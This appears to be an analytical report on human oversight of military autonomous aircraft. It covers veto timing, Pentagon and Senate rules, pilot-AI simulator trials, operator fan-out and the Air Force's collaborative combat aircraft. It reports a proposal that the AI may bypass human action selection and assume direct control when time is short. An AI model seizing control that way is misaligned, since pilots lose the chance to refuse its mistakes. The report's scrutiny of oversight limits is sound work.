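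At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto an action. Suppose the aircraft allows 10 seconds. If the operator needs 4 seconds to read the recommendation and 5 to check it, and the stop command takes 2 seconds to arrive, the veto comes a second too late. The operator still has formal authority but has lost oversight. From level 7 upwards, people can control the first action only through limits that someone set beforehand.

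Those limits work only if the machine can tell when it is about to break them. Software can check a minimum altitude or a map boundary against its own instruments. A rule against following the truck into a crowd depends on recognising a crowd, and the camera and software that do this may have failed. Limits that depend on this kind of recognition matter most in complex and unpredictable places, where RITA wants its systems to work and where minimal supervision is hardest to justify.

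### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

For weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander could arguably satisfy it by choosing the area, the targets and the time limit before launch, which would fit both of RITA's statements. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it does not specify how closely people should supervise a machine that only searches or carries supplies.

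In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require systems to allow supervision by human operators, give them adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene, stop the system or take manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind the selection of targets. Limits set before launch would therefore not be enough. The draft does not specify how much time operators should have. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

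### An adaptive-autonomy testbed

Some early data come from STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how pilots and AI can pass control back and forth. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. They work for the French defence company Thales, a French air force research centre and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants fly a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace.

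A preliminary trial compared three arrangements. In the first, participants flew without assistance. In the second, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the third, which the paper calls dynamic control, an AI recommended taking over and the participant accepted or refused. This third arrangement is level 5 on the scale above.

| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | Dynamic control |
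|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load, but they do not give the number of participants or any test of statistical significance. The group appears to have been very small, since all the averages fit eight flights per arrangement, which would be four people flying each one twice. If each flight had three targets, as the paper's example map does, participants missed 8 of 24 without assistance, 3 with the autopilot and 2 with dynamic control, so the AI's advantage over an ordinary autopilot would be one target.

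Practice may also account for some of the improvement. The paper lists the six sessions as no assistance, autopilot and dynamic control, then the same three again, and the mission stayed largely the same throughout. If participants flew in that order, they reached dynamic control last in each round, when they had the most practice.

The results also omit how often participants refused the AI's recommendations and whether any were wrong. Without this information, the trial cannot show whether participants were using their authority or going along with a system that happened to be right. The same gap limits many studies of trust calibration.

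For future systems, Paul and colleagues recommend dividing authority by the kind of decision. The AI would handle fast physical control and routine procedures, while people would set goals, weigh safety against efficiency and judge what kind of situation they are in. Military doctrine could bar the AI from some functions. But they also say that when time is short, the system may let the AI "bypass human action selection and assume direct control". People could still set the conditions in advance, so authority would remain bounded in RITA's sense. However, the pilot would lose the chance to refuse when a mistake would be hardest to reverse. STAR-SKY has an automatic mode in which the AI takes control under preset criteria, but the trial did not include it.

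## Cooperating aircraft and the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft

An operator who directs several aircraft has less time for each one. Directing several aircraft also adds decisions about how they work together, such as which one searches which road and which takes over when another runs low on fuel. The better the aircraft coordinate among themselves, the fewer of these decisions the operator has to make. Research on cooperation between machines is therefore part of human-machine teaming research, even when no people take part in it.

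### How many aircraft one person can run

Researchers in human-robot interaction use a rough estimate called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can run:

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time needed to attend to it) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can search for 90 seconds before it needs the operator, who then spends 30 seconds on it. While it works alone, the operator has time for three others, so the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4.

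That is a ceiling, because it assumes that the aircraft ask for help in perfect rotation and that the operator never rests. In practice requests bunch together and form a queue. If both times vary at random around the same averages (in an exponential distribution), a standard queueing model gives these results:

| Aircraft | Average wait for the operator | Average number working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 0.75 |
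| 2 | 7.5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18 seconds | 2.0 |
| 4 | 31 seconds | 2.4 |

With perfect rotation, three of the four aircraft would be working at any moment. With random requests, an average of 2.4 are working, and the fourth aircraft adds only about half as much work as the first. Switching between aircraft also takes time. If the operator needs 15 seconds to recall what an aircraft was doing, attending to it takes 45 seconds and the fan-out falls to three.

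Emergencies lower the number further. Suppose missiles threaten all four aircraft at once, and each aircraft needs 30 seconds of help and can last 45 seconds without it. The operator reaches the first aircraft immediately and the second after 30 seconds, but the third only after 60 seconds, which is too late. Jamming and bad weather tend to cause simultaneous emergencies because they affect every aircraft in the area.

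Fan-out is also calculated as if the machines were independent. Four aircraft form six pairs and eight form 28, and the aircraft in any pair may conflict over a target or airspace. If an operator has to settle these conflicts, the work grows faster than the number of aircraft. Cooperation between the aircraft can remove most of that work. If it also doubles the time each aircraft can work alone, to 180 seconds, the fan-out rises from four to seven.

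However, the problems that still reach the operator may be harder. Understanding why four aircraft jointly chose a bad plan takes longer than checking one aircraft's mistake. If attending to a problem now takes 90 seconds, the fan-out is 180/90 + 1 = 3, which is lower than without cooperation.

### Redistributing tasks

The consortium's most directly relevant title is *A Decentralized Framework for Resource-Constrained Task Redistribution*, by Reid, Reliford and colleagues. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) lists it in its April symposium programme, without an abstract or results. The authors include Sonya Smith, RITA's executive director, and Anaiya Reliford, a senior research scientist there who works on air and space autonomy, according to a RITA interview. Another author, Anietie Andy of Howard, leads one of RITA's task-order projects.

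In a decentralised scheme, the aircraft reassign work among themselves without a central controller, often by auction. Suppose aircraft A has three roads to search but fuel for only two, so it offers the third to its neighbours. Aircraft B is closer, but it would need 12 minutes of fuel and has only 10 to spare. Aircraft C would need 20 minutes and has 25, so it takes the road. The operator needs, at most, to be told of the change. The title does not specify whether Reid and colleagues use an auction or another method.

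*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Encoding for Resilient, Decentralized Multi-Agent Tasking*, a related paper from Bowie State University by Kyeremateng-Boateng, Herron and colleagues, studies simulated agents on a grid. Each agent sees only its own state and its assigned tasks, and gets no reward for finishing a task after its deadline. Darsana Josyula co-wrote both this paper and the RITA-funded work on pursuit described below, but that does not make this paper RITA research.

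### Passing messages over broken links

Aircraft must receive word of a task before they can bid for it. In *A Unified Naming and Addressing Scheme for Hybrid DTN/NDN Communication Protocols*, Langrin and Blackstone (2026) try to connect two kinds of network designed to cope with poor links. Delay-tolerant networking (DTN) addresses a message to a particular machine and stores it along the way until the next link opens. In named data networking (NDN), a machine requests data by name, and any machine that holds a copy can send it.

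The two networks use incompatible names. Langrin and Blackstone give each item one shared name, and a gateway between the networks translates it into the form each one uses, so neither has to change its own rules. An item listed under sensors, temperature and room 101 keeps those labels in both networks, and the gateway changes only what comes before them.

They tested the scheme on 50 simulated machines, half on each network, with a 5 per cent failure rate. Messages took about 0.3 seconds on average within one network and nearly 1 second between networks. Delivery succeeded every time within DTN and about 96 per cent of the time in every case that involved NDN. NDN had the same success rate on its own, so translation does not seem to lose messages.

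The simulation ran in a Python notebook and involved no flying aircraft. Its general failure rate is also weak evidence of what would happen if jamming cut a link for several minutes. Storing messages during such an outage could create a problem for oversight. A map update that arrives two minutes late may still be useful, but an order to descend could be dangerous by then, so commands would need an expiry time. The paper does not discuss commands from an operator.

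### Pursuit by a team

Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer (2026), in *Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains*, study how one or more pursuers can catch a moving intruder. They combine a classical method, which predicts where the intruder will be and steers towards that point, with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The pursuer's heading is a weighted mixture:

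heading = ω × classical heading + (1 − ω) × learned heading

The weight ω starts near 1, so the pursuer at first relies mostly on geometry. During training, ω falls as the learned part improves. The simulated intruder's speed also rises in stages, from 0.7 to 1.1 times the pursuer's speed.

In tests with one pursuer, the hybrid caught the intruder in 94 per cent of 100 runs and the classical method in 24 per cent. But the hybrid pursuer flew at 10 metres per second and the classical one at 4, against intruders that flew at up to 5. The tests therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from learning. The hybrid typically caught the intruder 2.8 times as fast, but it also flew 2.5 times as fast.

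The classical method was also a weak baseline. Its formula calculates when the pursuer and intruder would be closest if the pursuer kept its present course, and the pursuer then aims for the intruder's position at that moment. Suppose a pursuer flies east at 5 metres per second, and an intruder 10 metres to its east flies north at 3. The correct aim is 7.5 metres ahead of the intruder, but the formula gives 4.4. Repeated corrections bring the aim closer to the correct point but make the chase longer.

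The team experiment is fairer because the paper lists one top speed for all pursuers. Four pursuers guarded two stations against three slightly faster intruders. The pursuers shared radar detections and decided whether to help one another. The researchers trained the two sides alternately, so each learned to counter the other's tactics. Hybrid teams kept every intruder out in 78.5 per cent of runs, compared with 52.3 per cent for classical teams. When one pursuer chased an intruder, its partner often moved to cover the station or an escape route, although no one had programmed it to.

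Akinmolayan and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that the hybrid team learned to resist decoys and concentrate on the intruders' leader. The hybrid team caught 72 per cent of leaders and 82 per cent of the other intruders, and its improvement over the classical team was slightly smaller for leaders.

They argue that operators or investigators could interpret the system by splitting each heading into its classical and learned parts. The split would show how far the pursuer departed from a simple geometric course, but not why. As training shifts weight to the learned part, the split explains less of the pursuer's behaviour.

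### Planning a path around a threat

The path-planning paper that Qiang Le presented at the symposium credits contract FA955023D0001, which the contract record on HigherGov identifies as RITA's, so RITA's contract did pay for it. In it, Le, Yang and Weintraub (2026), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control Methods for Path Planning*, send one simulated vehicle past one circular no-go zone. A conventional optimiser treats the zone as a constraint that the path has to satisfy. The learned planner instead chooses a change of heading every quarter of a second, after training on this reward:

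reward = 3,000 × closeness to the goal − 500 × closeness to the zone's centre − 1.5 × (change of heading)²

On the main test route, the optimiser took about 8 seconds to find a path that takes 5.54 seconds to travel. Le and colleagues report that the trained planner finds paths hundreds of times faster. Its path took 5.5 seconds to travel, slightly less than the optimiser's, but the planner only has to get near the goal. For a vehicle that can turn freely, the shortest route is two straight lines joined by an arc around the circle, which is about 1,053 units long and would take 5.27 seconds. Neither path was that short, although limits on turning may explain some of the gap.

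The learned planner fails from some starting points. A version trained from a single starting point worked mainly near the route it had practised. Another, trained from random starting points, worked mostly near the destination and produced poorer paths. Le and colleagues map the starting points where each version succeeds and suggest using the map before a mission. The map would help an operator decide when to delegate to the planner, if the real threat resembles the simulated one.

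A penalty in the reward for approaching an area the operator has forbidden discourages the vehicle from entering it but does not prevent it from doing so. To enforce the limit, separate software would have to reject any path that crosses the area, which is an easy check for a fixed circle. In a follow-up, *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Arc-search Interior-Point Method for Path Planning*, Yang, Le and Weintraub (2026) combine the learned planner with a numerical optimiser and report better paths in simulation.

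None of the three RITA-funded papers with published results includes a human operator:

| Work | Authors' affiliations | Funding | Evidence | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid, Reliford and colleagues | Include RITA and Howard | Not given in the programme | Title only | Unknown |
| Langrin and Blackstone | RITA at Howard | RITA's contract | Simulated network | None |
| Akinmolayan and colleagues | Bowie State, AFRL | RITA's contract | Simulated pursuit | None |
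| Le and colleagues | Hampton, AFRL | RITA's contract | Simulated path planning | None |

They report capture rates, travel times and delivery rates, but not how often the machines would need a person or for how long. The fan-out formula depends on those two quantities, so the effect on how many machines one operator can handle is unknown.

### Collaborative combat aircraft in December 2026

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme has moved from prototypes to production. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril makes the FQ-44 Fury; the prototypes' designations begin with a Y. The Air Force cleared both aircraft for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*) and awarded the contracts four months early (Chomsky, *U.S. Air Force awards contracts for CCA Increment 1 aircraft*). It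 then planned to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, an increase over its recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury built in Ohio left Anduril's production line in July, while General Atomics was starting to manufacture its own aircraft. In September, the Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Singsit (2026) in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. On December 1, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave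 Desert.

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that directs their missions. In early 2026, it revealed that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI were developing this mission autonomy software. General Atomics had already flown the YFQ-42A with Collins's system, and Shield AI expected to begin tests on Anduril's YFQ-44A within months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

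In June the Air Force put six companies into a pool of software suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitive phases and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. All six must follow a government-owned software architecture, which should let the Air Force move a program between types of aircraft.

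Chomsky reports that operator feedback and combat performance will help determine what the Air Force pays. This gives the companies a financial reason to listen to pilots. Feedback alone would be a poor measure of trust calibration, since pilots may like software that is pleasant to use but sometimes wrong.

### The pilot's part

The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous and intends them to extend the reach and awareness of crewed fighters. A fighter pilot would assign them tasks, and software would fly them. In November 2025, General Atomics announced that an F-22 pilot had used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet that the company uses to test this kind of control.

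Early Air Force plans assumed two CCAs for each fighter. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, explained in March 2023 that the figure of 1,000 CCAs was based on two for each of 200 next-generation fighters and 300 F-35s. The ratio was a basis for budgeting, not a measured limit on what pilots can manage, but it is consistent with the simple fan-out example. In that example, each aircraft takes a quarter of the operator's time, so a pilot who spends half the time flying and fighting could direct two at most, before allowing for queues or emergencies.

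The June contract announcement gives no figures for pilots' workload or trust, or for the number of aircraft each pilot would command. Some evidence on workload and trust comes from research outside both RITA and the CCA programme. Agbeyibor's *Human AI Collaboration* presents preliminary results from two simulator studies conducted at the Georgia Institute of Technology under an Office of Naval Research grant. In both, a person without pilot training was aboard a simulated aircraft controlled by an AI pilot.

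In the first study, nine emergency medical technicians and one doctor carried out medical evacuations while caring for a patient. All completed their missions, but workload and errors increased in the more complex scenarios. Participants wanted to see more of the AI's reasoning and to free their hands by speaking to the AI.

In the second study, participants classified 10 or 20 ships while working with AI pilots that behaved in different ways. The larger number of ships raised workload and reduced situation awareness. High workload was associated with poor mission results, but participants' reported trust in the AI was not significantly related to results. Participants with AI experience tended to distrust the system, while those without it tended to trust it too much.

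Situation awareness was best when participants had to evaluate the AI's suggestions and accept or veto them. But evaluating suggestions takes time, which makes it harder to increase the number of aircraft per pilot. A design that required less input from the pilot would raise that number but could leave the pilot less aware of what the aircraft are doing. The studies cannot show how much input would be best for CCAs, since each participant dealt with one aircraft and did not have to fly another at the same time.

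### RITA's documented link to the programme

In its 2025 brief, the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) lists CCAs and Next Generation Air Dominance, the Air Force's programme for a new crewed fighter, as examples of platforms whose collaboration it wants to improve. AFRL sponsors RITA, and AFRL engineers co-wrote the pursuit and path-planning papers. One of them, David Casbeer, leads the laboratory's team on cooperative control of uncrewed aircraft. In *Advanced Control and Intelligent Systems* (2026), RITA presents the pursuit and networking papers as examples of its capabilities.

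No public task order, test or technology transfer is known to have brought RITA's work into the CCA programme. None of the publication titles on RITA's research page mentions CCAs. RITA's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) lists meetings, papers and a new laboratory at Norfolk State, but no CCA test. Neither Howard nor RITA is among the six software suppliers, so RITA's methods would probably have to reach the aircraft through one of those companies or through AFRL.

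RITA may have contributed to CCA through unpublished work. According to its brief, it had more than 25 active task-order projects in the centre's second year, far more than its public papers cover, and some of the work may be classified. The published methods suit tasks that a CCA might perform, such as intercepting an intruder or staying out of a missile's range. But they are at an early stage, with pursuers that fly at 10 metres per second or less and a single threat that never moves.
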